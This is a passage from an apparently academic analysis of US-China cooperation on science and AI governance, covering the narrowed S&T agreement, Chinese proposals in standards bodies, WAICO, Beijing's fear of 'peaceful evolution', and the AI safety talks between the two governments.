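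Both readings can be partly right, because the complaints call for different remedies. If China withholds flu strains, the United States has a reason to demand better access, but ending joint flu research would leave it with no access at all. The new terms on data and exit bans are similar corrections. Excluding AI addresses a separate fear, that joint research will strengthen the Chinese military, which better terms would not remove. Neither complaint explains very well why the agreement is limited to governments. Seligsohn and Kennedy suggest that this limit may have been meant to reduce opposition at home.

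An earlier dispute over inventions shows that ordinary procedures could sometimes fix unequal terms without either government having to give up joint research. The agreement called for fair sharing of jointly developed technology, but Chinese regulations gave improvements to whichever party made them. Cohen says this meant the Chinese side for work done in China. The United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization in March 2018, and China changed the regulations a year later. The United States was also imposing tariffs at the time, so the case may not have been the only reason for the change.

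The bans of 2026 are harder to defend as corrections, because they exclude whole institutions regardless of the project. Their supporters can reply that Chinese universities cannot refuse to help the military, and that some of the evidence against the universities may be secret. But even when the danger is real, restrictions can go further than it requires, because officials have a reason to be overcautious. An official may lose her job for approving a project that leaks technology, but she will probably never hear again about a project she blocked that would have improved flood warnings.

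### Did narrowing save the agreement?

Seligsohn told Newsday that the limited scope and stronger safeguards would allow cooperation to continue "through a more difficult relationship". During the talks, *Landmark US-China science deal's renewal hinges on personal safety, reciprocity concerns* (Razdan) quoted a scholar who also thought the agreement would not be renewed without compromise. Both may be right, but the Biden administration did not need its opponents' votes, because the agreement is not a treaty that the Senate must approve. Narrowing the agreement also did not win those opponents over. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the renewal an attempt to "tie the hands of the incoming administration".

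Narrowing the agreement may have done more to protect it after the change of president. Marco Rubio had been an outspoken opponent of scientific cooperation with China as a senator, and as secretary of state he took over the department responsible for the agreement. His department nevertheless published the protocol, and CGTN still described the agreement as a continuing framework in May 2026. An agreement limited to earthquakes and farm pests does so little that a hostile administration has little reason to end it.

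The agreement is a case of capture by rivalry, and it shows that cooperation can narrow again after it has widened. Thirty-six years of growing contact had given thousands of American scientists a reason to defend the agreement, as Haas would have expected, but they could not keep their universities in it. If the budget office's rule takes effect as the *Post* described it, the agreement could remain legally in force until its five-year term ends in August 2029, but with almost no American funding.

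## Can technical bodies carry Chinese political norms outward?

While the US government was cutting back joint research with China, Chinese companies and officials were taking a larger role in writing the technical standards that other countries use. These standards specify what a product must do or how it connects to other products. Reverse spillover, in which joint bodies adopt the norms of an authoritarian member, would be easy to miss in these documents because they are long and few people outside the industry read them.

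### From a proposal to a purchase

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a specialised United Nations agency, like those that disappointed functionalists in the 1960s and 1970s. It has 194 member states, but companies can also pay to join and may submit their own draft standards. A study group of engineers and officials works on each draft, often for about two years.

The ITU then uses one of two procedures. Most technical texts go out for four weeks of comment and become standards without a vote if nobody raises a serious objection. Texts with policy or regulatory implications go to governments for a longer consultation, and a single government can block them at the final meeting. A single government's power to block a text therefore depends largely on whether the study group regards it as purely technical.

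Standards for AI come mainly from a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards organisations, each with one vote. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and in a committee of this size at least five of them must promise to supply experts. The finished draft again needs two-thirds support, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If 30 countries vote and 21 are in favour, the draft fails despite 70% support, because 30% voted against.

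These standards are voluntary, but governments can make them compulsory through regulations or purchasing contracts. World Trade Organization rules encourage the first route, since members are supposed to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Suppose a city in a poor country wants a camera network but has nobody who can write forty pages of technical requirements. It can copy the ITU's standard, which is free to download, into its call for bids. A company that helped write the standard will already comply with it, and may also offer a loan.

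### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Besides equipment, the drafts described uses, including police checks on people in public places, the arrest of suspects and the monitoring of employees' attendance at work. Human rights lawyers objected that this went beyond technical specification into policy. Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, said almost no experts in human rights or data protection attended the meetings.

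A list of uses affects the rest of the design, even though it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them. A system for finding one face in a crowd needs a central database and a live link to the police, while a system for unlocking an office door needs neither. The choice of data fields can be political too. In 2021 IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, reported that Dahua and its competitor Hikvision had helped write Chinese police standards that called for software to record people's ethnicity. If an international standard included such a field, every compliant database would have a place to record ethnicity, and a later government could start filling it in.

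In June 2019, the ITU adopted a design from ZTE and China Telecom for smart street lights that would make it easy to add video monitoring. The ITU had reportedly approved about half of the surveillance proposals that Chinese companies made over three years.

There is much less evidence that these documents changed how any police force behaves. A government that buys Chinese cameras gets Chinese design choices whether or not the ITU has approved them, and it may have wanted to watch its citizens anyway. Similarly, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, as well as to Iran and Russia, mainly because of domestic politics rather than imitation of China.

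The same problem could arise in work on AI risk. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes an AI safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry. Its "content safety" category covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and major national policies, so a model can apparently count as less safe because of what it writes about Taiwan.

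A category like that can go unnoticed in an average score. Suppose Belmar, a one-party state, persuades a joint committee to adopt a test that gives equal weight to cyber misuse, biological misuse, reliability and political content. A model from Arden, a democracy, scores 90 on each of the first three and 30 on political content, for an average of 75. Belmar's model scores 80 on each of the first three and 90 on political content, for an average of 82.5. If a third country requires an average of at least 80, it will reject Arden's model even though it did better on every recognised safety risk, and the official who applies the rule may never see the separate scores.

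### New IP

Huawei's "New IP" was a much more ambitious proposal. Internet Protocol, or IP, is the set of rules for addressing data and moving it between networks. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telecoms companies and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on a successor. They argued that the existing protocol would not be fast or dependable enough for uses such as remote surgery and holograms.

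Critics thought the design would give states more control over the internet. It would tie traffic more closely to verified identities, and it included a command that could make the network stop carrying data to or from a particular address. Attackers often disable a website by flooding it with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, and the command could help stop them by cutting those computers off. American researchers had proposed a similar mechanism in 2008. But a government that controls the network could use the same command to cut off a dissident.

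The choice of venue was also political. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers in which governments have no votes, maintains the existing protocol. Moving the work to the ITU would have given states the final decision. The task force replied in March 2020 that engineers could adapt the existing protocols and that a parallel effort would duplicate their work. The United States, Britain and other European countries also objected, while Russia supported the proposal.

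The ITU did not approve New IP. Its advisory group on standards had not agreed to the proposal by the end of 2020, and the 2022 assembly that sets its programme of standards work gave it no mandate. Supporters brought back parts of it under other names, with little success, and Huawei put more effort into promoting extensions to the current protocol. The internet scholar Milton Mueller had argued from the start that the alarm was exaggerated, because a new protocol is of little use until other networks adopt it. He was probably right that ITU approval would not have been enough to replace the internet, but it could still have given governments that wanted more control a respectable document to cite.

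### How much influence does China have?

China's presence in standards bodies has grown. The US-China Business Council found that the number of ISO committees and subcommittees with a Chinese secretariat rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020, though Germany still ran about twice as many as China. In 2019, according to *Nikkei*, China sent the ITU 830 technical documents on wired communications, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined.

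Neither number measures how much of the resulting standards China wrote. A secretariat organises meetings and circulates drafts, which gives it some control over timing, but its staff are supposed to be neutral. A single standard can attract dozens of documents, some of which only correct wording in others. Local governments in China have paid companies for helping to develop international standards, so companies make some submissions mainly to collect the subsidy.

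It isn't always clear which country a leadership post belongs to. Wael William Diab, the first chair of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, worked for Huawei, while the American National Standards Institute provided the secretariat. The subcommittee's leadership could be counted as Chinese or American, depending on whether the count is based on the chair's employer or the secretariat.

Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, was secretary-general of the ITU from 2015 to 2022. He publicly defended Huawei against American accusations, and critics feared that he would help Chinese proposals. Yet New IP failed during his term, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won the election to succeed him. Senior posts probably help a country in small ways, such as deciding which topics get a workshop, but Zhao's was not enough to overcome open opposition to New IP from several large governments.

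Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to take part. If a standard requires a technique that Huawei has patented, Huawei can charge everyone who uses it. In the early 2000s China promoted its own security standard for wireless networks, WAPI, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. ISO members rejected it in 2006 in favour of a rival that American companies supported. Wong and Fedasiuk treat the commercial and political motives together, arguing that the spread of Chinese rules would make it easier for Chinese companies to sell AI models and more expensive for American ones to compete. That is a good reason for Washington to care, but a gain in Huawei's market share does not by itself show that anyone has adopted the Communist Party's norms.

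### Western governments and the same bodies

Western states and companies have used standards to spread their own preferences for much longer than China has. Basu notes that the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies. American officials wanted information to move freely across borders and wanted companies and engineers to share in decisions. China disliked both ideas but had to connect to the internet largely on those terms, while censoring it at home.

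The influence has not always been liberal. Many countries outside Europe use European telecoms standards that describe how operators should give police access to calls. In the mid-2000s the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted a method of generating random numbers for encryption, which appeared in both American and ISO/IEC standards. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output and so read the encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had deliberately built in this weakness, and the American standards agency withdrew the method the following year.

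This may be the best-documented case of a state getting a hidden interest into an international standard. It also led experts from allied countries to distrust the NSA's motives when the agency later proposed two new encryption methods, and in 2018 the joint ISO and IEC committee decided not to include the methods in its encryption standard. A standards body can therefore resist a powerful government, but only if enough of its members have experts who understand the proposal, and the poorer countries most likely to copy a finished standard are the least likely to have such experts.

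### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also begun to build its own body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), though the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). He described the organisation as still being set up.

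Almost nobody would object to WAICO's stated principles. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions the purposes of the UN Charter, a "people-centered principle", and consultation among members. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy, adds respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". Those two phrases can mean that poor countries should choose their own technology, but also that outsiders should not criticise how a government treats its citizens.

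Under the agreement, WAICO's Council of members makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit observers. Most of the planned work is practical, such as training officials, doing joint research and matching countries that want AI systems with those that can supply them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among the main functions, so WAICO could eventually write specifications itself.

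The members include Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba, but also democracies such as Brazil and South Africa. The United States and the European Union's members have not joined, and neither has India, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. According to SESEC, most members have limited technical capabilities, and it is unclear whether they will shape the organisation or simply adopt Chinese-led standards.

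*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI, chips and critical minerals. Li proposed WAICO about five months before the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, so it is doubtful that WAICO began as a response. But the two now compete for members. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had endorsed an American statement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Kazakhstan had alarmed American officials by joining both groups.

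China makes no such demand in public. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, another Xinhua report (孙 and 周, 2026), says that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary restrictions on its AI development. This assurance makes joining easier, but it also suggests that the organisation will not ask much of its members at first.

Experts outside China disagree about how much WAICO will matter. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues that it can make Chinese approaches seem normal by training officials and setting standards, and that members may then promote those approaches in more influential bodies. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects norms to spread more through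 the Chinese infrastructure and AI models that members install than through WAICO's documents.

WAICO's 38 founding members make up about a fifth of the ITU's member states, so an agreed position among them would matter in a contested vote. Basu expects China to use WAICO in roughly this way at the United Nations. But he also finds that developing countries have not accepted China's vision in full and often see value in human rights safeguards, even while they buy Chinese products. Sending officials to the same seminar in Shanghai will not necessarily lead Brazil and Belarus to vote together.

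Chinese models may carry political choices more directly than any standard. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might automatically censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever someone uses it. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so users can download and retrain them. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A ministry with few engineers is more likely to use the model without retraining it.

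### Has anyone shown reverse spillover?

To show that technical bodies carry Chinese political norms outward, we would need evidence that a norm came from China, that a joint body adopted it, and that other members changed their behaviour as a result. New IP does not meet the second condition, because no joint body adopted it. The surveillance standards partly meet it, because the ITU approved some Chinese designs that make monitoring easier, but there is no good evidence that other members changed their behaviour as a result. WAICO is too new to judge, and it would be a weak test anyway. China founded and hosts it, so its adoption of Chinese norms would not show that cooperation had changed any other member's political views.

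UN resolutions are also weak evidence. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to development and national sovereignty. A few months earlier it had adopted, with China's support, an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Governments often accept each other's general language when they give up nothing by doing so.

Reverse spillover is plausible, and the ITU cases show how it could begin, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in AI governance. China also does not need joint safety work with democracies to spread its norms. It can do so through the ITU, where it has been a member for decades, through WAICO, or by exporting cameras and AI models. All of these routes would stay open if democracies refused to exchange accident reports with Beijing.

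Joint safety work could still help spread Chinese political norms. If the United States signed a definition of AI risk that included threats to "social stability", other governments could cite American approval when they censored their critics. But in a bilateral agreement, such as one that might result from the official AI dialogue, American negotiators can refuse any term they dislike. They have less control in a large standards body, particularly if they stay away. Basu reports that the Trump administration has cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy and withdrawn from several groups that promoted digital rights. Wong and Fedasiuk, who are among the more alarmed American writers on Chinese influence, want the United States to take part in international work on AI rules for this reason. Under the ITU's faster procedure, a surveillance standard can pass because nobody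 who would have objected read the draft during the four-week comment period.

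## Why does fear of peaceful evolution limit what Beijing will join?

The Chinese Communist Party has worried about Western influence since the 1950s, long before Western governments began to worry about Chinese norms spreading through joint bodies. The party calls the danger *peaceful evolution*, a suspected Western strategy of changing China's political system through contact instead of war. Mitrany hoped that practical cooperation would slowly weaken people's attachment to their own state, and a party official could easily take that hope for the same strategy.

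### What Mao read in Dulles

In January 1953 John Foster Dulles, about to become US secretary of state, told senators that people under Soviet rule could gain their freedom by a "process short of war", according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *peaceful evolution*. The Scholar's Stage's *Maoist Echoes* traces this hope to his predecessor, Dean Acheson, who wrote in 1949 that China's "democratic individualism" would eventually reassert itself.

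Dulles explained his reasoning in San Francisco in December 1958. In the excerpts that Time printed, he argued that communist countries could not industrialise without educating their people, and that educated people would see through Marxism and want more consumer goods. He expected these pressures to change the regimes, especially if the West denied them successes abroad. Contact with Americans played little part in this theory. The United States had an embargo on China at the time, and Dulles was counting on China's own schools, not on American visitors. Clinton's 2000 speech on trade gave the party a much clearer example of an American leader who expected contact to bring political change.

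Mao Zedong took Dulles very seriously. Bo (1991), in *Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'*, recalls Mao saying that one had to read Dulles word by word with an English dictionary. In November 1959, Mao gave a small meeting of leaders in Hangzhou three of Dulles's speeches, with commentaries his secretary had written from Mao's remarks. In one speech, Dulles had said that giving up force meant peaceful "change", not keeping things as they were. Mao asked whom Dulles wanted to change, and answered "countries like ours".

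Dulles had died that May, and by then Mao was at least as worried about Moscow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had cancelled his promise to help China build nuclear weapons and was seeking better relations with Washington. This easing of tensions, which would reassure most governments, was part of what alarmed Mao. He concluded that Khrushchev had abandoned Marxism and that his speeches reflected the change Dulles wanted.

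Mao also used the idea against critics at home. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had criticised Mao's economic policies that summer, and the party soon treated him as proof that China had its own "revisionists". Bo, though loyal to Mao's memory, thought Mao had been wrong to see Peng's criticism as part of a combined attack by enemies inside and outside the country.

### From Tiananmen to the Soviet collapse

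The idea became prominent again after June 1989, when the army crushed the protests in Beijing. In *We Are Confident That We Can Handle China's Affairs Well*, Deng (1989) told the physicist Tsung-Dao Lee that capitalist countries had turned to peaceful evolution after failing to defeat socialism with weapons. Two weeks after the Berlin Wall opened that November, he told Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's former president, that the West was staging "a third world war without gunsmoke".

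In the talk with Nyerere, published as *We Must Adhere To Socialism and Prevent Peaceful Evolution Towards Capitalism* (1989), Deng said that Eastern Europe's trouble had "started from inside" and that China's leaders were partly to blame for China's. Two general secretaries of the party had failed to stop what he called bourgeois liberalisation. He also told Lee that China would be doomed without economic reform and opening to the world. He wanted to keep foreign investment but remove any official who allowed foreign political influence to come with it.

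Other leaders doubted that this was possible. The historian Roderick MacFarquhar (1992) wrote in *Deng's Last Campaign* that the veteran economic planner Chen Yun believed capitalist practices and foreign influence were undermining communist rule. Chen's ally Deng Liqun wanted the party to make the struggle against peaceful evolution a central task alongside economic growth.

Deng Xiaoping went to Shenzhen in January 1992 to defend its special economic zone, where foreign companies had been investing since 1980. The Soviet Union had dissolved the month before, which might have settled the argument in Chen's favour. Deng called for more foreign investment and said that political control remained in China's hands, according to the South China Morning Post's *Do not turn back*. Shenzhen already had an 86-kilometre fence meant to stop the corruption and drugs that came with opening from spreading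 inland. Conservatives in the propaganda department delayed national coverage of Deng's tour for about two months, but he won the argument. Foreign investors committed $14.6 billion in the first half of 1992, more than four times the 1991 figure by MacFarquhar's account.

The Chinese Communist Party kept studying the Soviet collapse. In a paper that CSIS summarises, Li Shenming, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, stressed the role of a "fifth column" inside the Soviet Communist Party that spread Western values. He warned that the West was trying to infiltrate China too, including through cultural and economic exchange. Li and Evangelista both think that Soviet insiders with Western ideas mattered a great deal. A Western reader may find the story of Velikhov and the seismologists encouraging, but a Chinese security official could read it as a warning about physicists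 who have American friends and access to the leader.

### Document No. 9 and the law on foreign organisations

In April 2013, five months after Xi Jinping took over the party, its General Office sent officials a confidential notice known as Document No. 9. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, which appears in English in ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013). The notice listed seven trends that the party considered dangerous, including support for constitutional democracy, "universal values", civil society and Western ideas of journalism. The General Office accused Western embassies, media and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in China of cultivating "anti-government forces". It expected that, for as long as the party ruled, the West would keep promoting "color revolutions", a name for the protest movements that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and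 Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005.

If the General Office was right about that, no Western government could reassure Beijing by changing its policy. But the notice also defended China's economic opening, since the seventh trend it warned against included the view that reform and opening had gone too far. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* found that a February 2023 notice repeated the warnings against Western constitutional ideas.

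A law on foreign NGOs, in force since January 2017, gave officials a procedure for separating useful contact from political contact. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was the law's main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*. The police also took over registering foreign groups. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* explains that the Ministry of Civil Affairs had previously overseen these groups.

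Under the law's official English text, foreign groups may work on the economy, education, science, culture, health, sport, the environment, and poverty and disaster relief. They may not engage in or fund political activities. A group that wants an office needs an approved Chinese organisation to supervise it, and must submit its projects and budget for the coming year. It may not raise donations in China and generally may not recruit members there. The police can enter its premises, copy its documents and inspect its bank accounts. The law also provides for rewards to groups that make outstanding contributions to public welfare.

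Trade and industry associations made up nearly 80% of the offices that foreign groups registered in 2021, according to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022). Few foreign groups worked on the media, human rights or religion. The law left local officials enough discretion to keep a group out without a written rule against it. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) counts 728 offices in March 2026, and 62 new ones in 2025, the most in five years. Contact is growing, but this is weak evidence of political openness, because the groups most likely to press for change cannot register.

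Xi has since built these concerns into a general doctrine. It makes countering ideological and political threats to one-party rule as important as national defence, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *hostile forces*. Officials say they are protecting "political security", a term they apply widely. *China's MSS warns of foreign spy agencies using pop-up ads* (Du, 2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security found a risk of "ideological infiltration" even in online advertising.

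The ministry has also warned about AI. *2026*, a post on Cowhig's translation blog (Cowhig, 2026), describes its warning that networks of AI accounts could produce persuasive, human-sounding text so cheaply that they might threaten the party's hold on power. The government is still promoting AI throughout the economy. Western safety researchers worry about machine persuasion too, but for a different reason, so the subject is a less natural one for cooperation than it looks. They mostly want to protect people's ability to make up their own minds, while the ministry wants to protect the party from what people might decide.

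### Why the filter blocks political spillover

A government that fears peaceful evolution can still accept functional spillover. If Belmar, the invented one-party state, finds that its port warnings are useless without information about power cuts, its transport ministry can propose adding power grids. The proposal comes from a state body, and the leadership can refuse it.

Political spillover would mostly have to come from outside the government. Suppose Belmar copies China's NGO law, and a society of port engineers from democratic Arden wants to open an office there. With a ministry's approval, the society can teach Belmar's engineers how to report faults, but it cannot sign them up as members or pay them to campaign for a joint inspectorate with stronger powers. Much of the lobbying that Haas expected from steelmakers and unions would count as foreign political activity under the law.

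Cultivated spillover would meet similar suspicion. An official who spends ten years in a joint secretariat and then urges her government to give it more authority is doing what Lindberg hoped for, but Li might see her as a member of the fifth column. This suspicion does not keep out all foreign influence. If Johnston is right, contact with foreign colleagues changed some of the views of China's arms control diplomats. But they worked on weapons for the foreign ministry, and the party could overrule them.

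### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI pact is worth 10 to Beijing, and losing political control would cost it 200. Let *p* be the amount by which Beijing thinks the pact raises the chance of losing control. The pact is then worth

10 − 200*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 10/200, or 5%. Beijing joins only if it puts the added risk below that.

Suppose Beijing's estimate is 2%, so the pact is worth 10 − 4, or 6. At the signing, an American official announces that cooperation on safety will open up Chinese politics. The text of the pact has not changed, but China's security officials now suspect that American visitors will be looking for sympathisers, and they raise their estimate to 8%. The pact is now worth 10 − 16, or −6, so Beijing withdraws and the Americans lose the safety benefits.

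| Version of the pact | Benefit | Added risk | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, no political aim announced | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Same text, political aim announced | 10 | 8% | −6 |
| Aim announced, but contact limited to a few officials | 8 | 3% | 2 |
| Wider pact with an independent secretariat | 16 | 9% | −2 |

In the third row, Beijing uses a filter to lower the risk, giving up some of the benefit, and the pact survives in a more limited form. In the fourth row, Beijing rejects the pact that would bring it the most practical benefit. It would do so even if nobody had announced anything, as long as it thought an independent staff was risky enough.

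The model leaves out the danger of having no pact. A serious AI accident could also threaten the party's control. If such an accident has a 3% chance of happening without a pact, and the party would lose the full 200, then a pact that prevents it is worth another 6 to Beijing, which can then accept an added risk of up to 8%.

It also treats Beijing as one person. In practice, the foreign ministry might get the credit for a pact while the security ministry would get the blame for infiltration, so the security ministry has little reason to care about the 10. Nobody can measure *p*. A leader who regards any loss of control as unacceptable would not weigh it against benefits.

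The largest uncertainty is how much difference an announcement would make. Beijing may already assume that Washington wants to transform China, as the General Office did in 2013. If so, keeping quiet may gain less than the table shows. A public statement could still do harm by making the pact harder for its Chinese supporters to defend to colleagues who oppose it. Whether Washington could honestly keep such an aim to itself is a separate question.

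### Cases in which China joined anyway

China joined the World Trade Organization even though American leaders had said openly that they hoped membership would change the country. This is consistent with the argument because the benefits of joining were enormous. If membership was worth 100 on the same scale, Beijing could have accepted an added risk of up to 50%. An AI pact that offers only an exchange of accident reports would bring Beijing much smaller benefits, although it should also cause less fear.

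Fear of peaceful evolution also did not stop China from ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepting international inspections of its chemical plants. Inspectors who check chemicals have no reason to question who governs the country. Intrusive checks on AI systems may therefore threaten political security less than a loosely defined programme of exchanges would, though Beijing may resist the checks for military reasons.

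China ratified the United Nations human rights covenant on economic and social rights in 2001, but declared that it would apply the right to form trade unions in line with its own laws, which do not permit independent ones. It signed the companion covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Fear of peaceful evolution seems to affect the terms on which China joins more than whether it joins, and it matters most where an agreement would let citizens organise.

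Motives other than fear of peaceful evolution can make Beijing cautious about joining agreements. China stayed out of the landmine ban, for example, because its army wanted to keep the weapons. The treaty record is also incomplete evidence, since diplomats seldom propose an agreement that they know Beijing will refuse.

### Belief, bargaining tactic or justification?

The best evidence that party leaders believe in the danger is that they describe it to one another in private. Mao's remarks in Hangzhou and Document No. 9 were both meant for internal audiences. The party has also given up useful foreign expertise to guard against the danger. Public texts are weaker evidence. Von Sydow (2025), in *Sources of instability*, notes that Chinese white papers are tools of public communication, though he still finds concern about domestic stability in the May 2025 white paper on national security.

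Officials can also use internal documents for political ends. Mao's warnings helped him against Peng, and Chen's followers used the same fear against Deng's reforms. Boehler reports in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire* that Yang Tianshi, a scholar and government adviser, complained that the drafters of Document No. 9 had mistakenly attributed people's legitimate calls for reform to hostile forces. The drafters may have sincerely believed this, but the mistake could also suit an official who wanted to silence critics.

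There is less evidence that the fear is a bargaining tactic. A government that was only pretending to be afraid would likely drop the subject after winning a concession. The United States separated trade from human rights in 1994 and supported China's entry into the WTO, yet the party's warnings about peaceful evolution grew stronger after 2012. Beijing may still exaggerate the fear in a particular negotiation to remove a clause it dislikes.

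Most likely, the belief is real and leaders decide how much weight to give it. Deng warned of a war without gunsmoke in 1989, then invited in more foreign capital in 1992 without saying he had been wrong. Xi could make a similar choice about AI if he wanted the benefits enough. A lower official probably could not, because it is safest for an official to refuse a foreign contact when unsure whether it is political.

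### The American fear

American officials worry about Chinese influence as well as Chinese spying. In 2019 American universities had about 100 Confucius Institutes, which are language centres backed by the Chinese government. By 2023 they had fewer than five. Congress had restricted some defence funding for universities that hosted the institutes, and critics accused them of discouraging discussion of subjects such as Tibet. The China Initiative and the later lists of banned institutions came mainly from fear of losing technology.

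Each government also has grounds to suspect the other of spying. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry protested after a CIA official allegedly described Chinese companies as legitimate targets for espionage, as Xinhua reported in *China slams US espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). Beijing may therefore worry that an American engineer who visits a Chinese laboratory to discuss AI accidents is both a possible spy and a possible source of political ideas.

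Beijing wants foreign technology but tries to keep out foreign politics, so it is difficult for it to accept a forum open to independent campaigners. Washington would be happy for Chinese engineers to learn about democracy, but it does not want them to take home its most advanced AI research. That makes joint work on building safer models difficult for Washington to accept. Both governments could accept an exchange of accident reports between two of their offices, provided the reports reveal little about how either country's systems work.

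## What has AI risk cooperation between the United States and China produced?

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The channel is close to an exchange of accident reports between two offices, which both governments could probably accept. The agreement followed three years of summits and talks that produced several joint statements but no organisation to carry them out.

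### From Bletchley to Lima

The United States and China first signed a common text on AI risk at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration, which 26 other countries and the European Union also signed, warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to identify shared risks and develop policies in response, but none took on an obligation that another government could check. The next day, a smaller group of friendly states, which included the United States but not China, backed a plan for governments to test powerful models before release.

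Later summits produced less agreement between the two countries. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025.

The two governments also began to talk directly. Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls. At the meeting, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation about American technology restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement. The two sides later discussed a second round but had not held one by the time Biden left office.

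Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their own summaries, so there is little doubt that they agreed. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China was therefore accepting an existing position, and it probably gave up little by doing so, since no government had said it wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. The statement gave neither side a way to check the software in the other's nuclear command system.

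In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over US arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Biden and Xi still extended their AI discussions to nuclear weapons. A general thaw in relations doesn't explain this very well, but Biden's wish for a last achievement before leaving office might. No further official work on the subject followed.

### Starting again in 2026

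Official AI talks resumed only after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, where the two governments agreed to launch a new round on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Congress, but it would also give a Chinese security official a reason to keep the talks short.

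Bessent gave two other reasons in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put "U.S. values on this, and then roll those out to the world". He was probably speaking to an American audience, but the Chinese Communist Party, which fears "peaceful evolution" (the erosion of its rule through Western influence), could easily take the second remark as a statement of intent.

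The new danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks may have mattered more than any of these arguments. Bessent was speaking soon after Anthropic, an American AI company, developed Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. He expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI, and his department was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses before attackers could use them. This helps explain why the Treasury, which does not usually handle arms control or technology safety, took such a large part in the talks. Haas thought a sudden common danger might bring very different governments together, and the events of spring 2026 fit that explanation about as well as they fit a thaw in relations.

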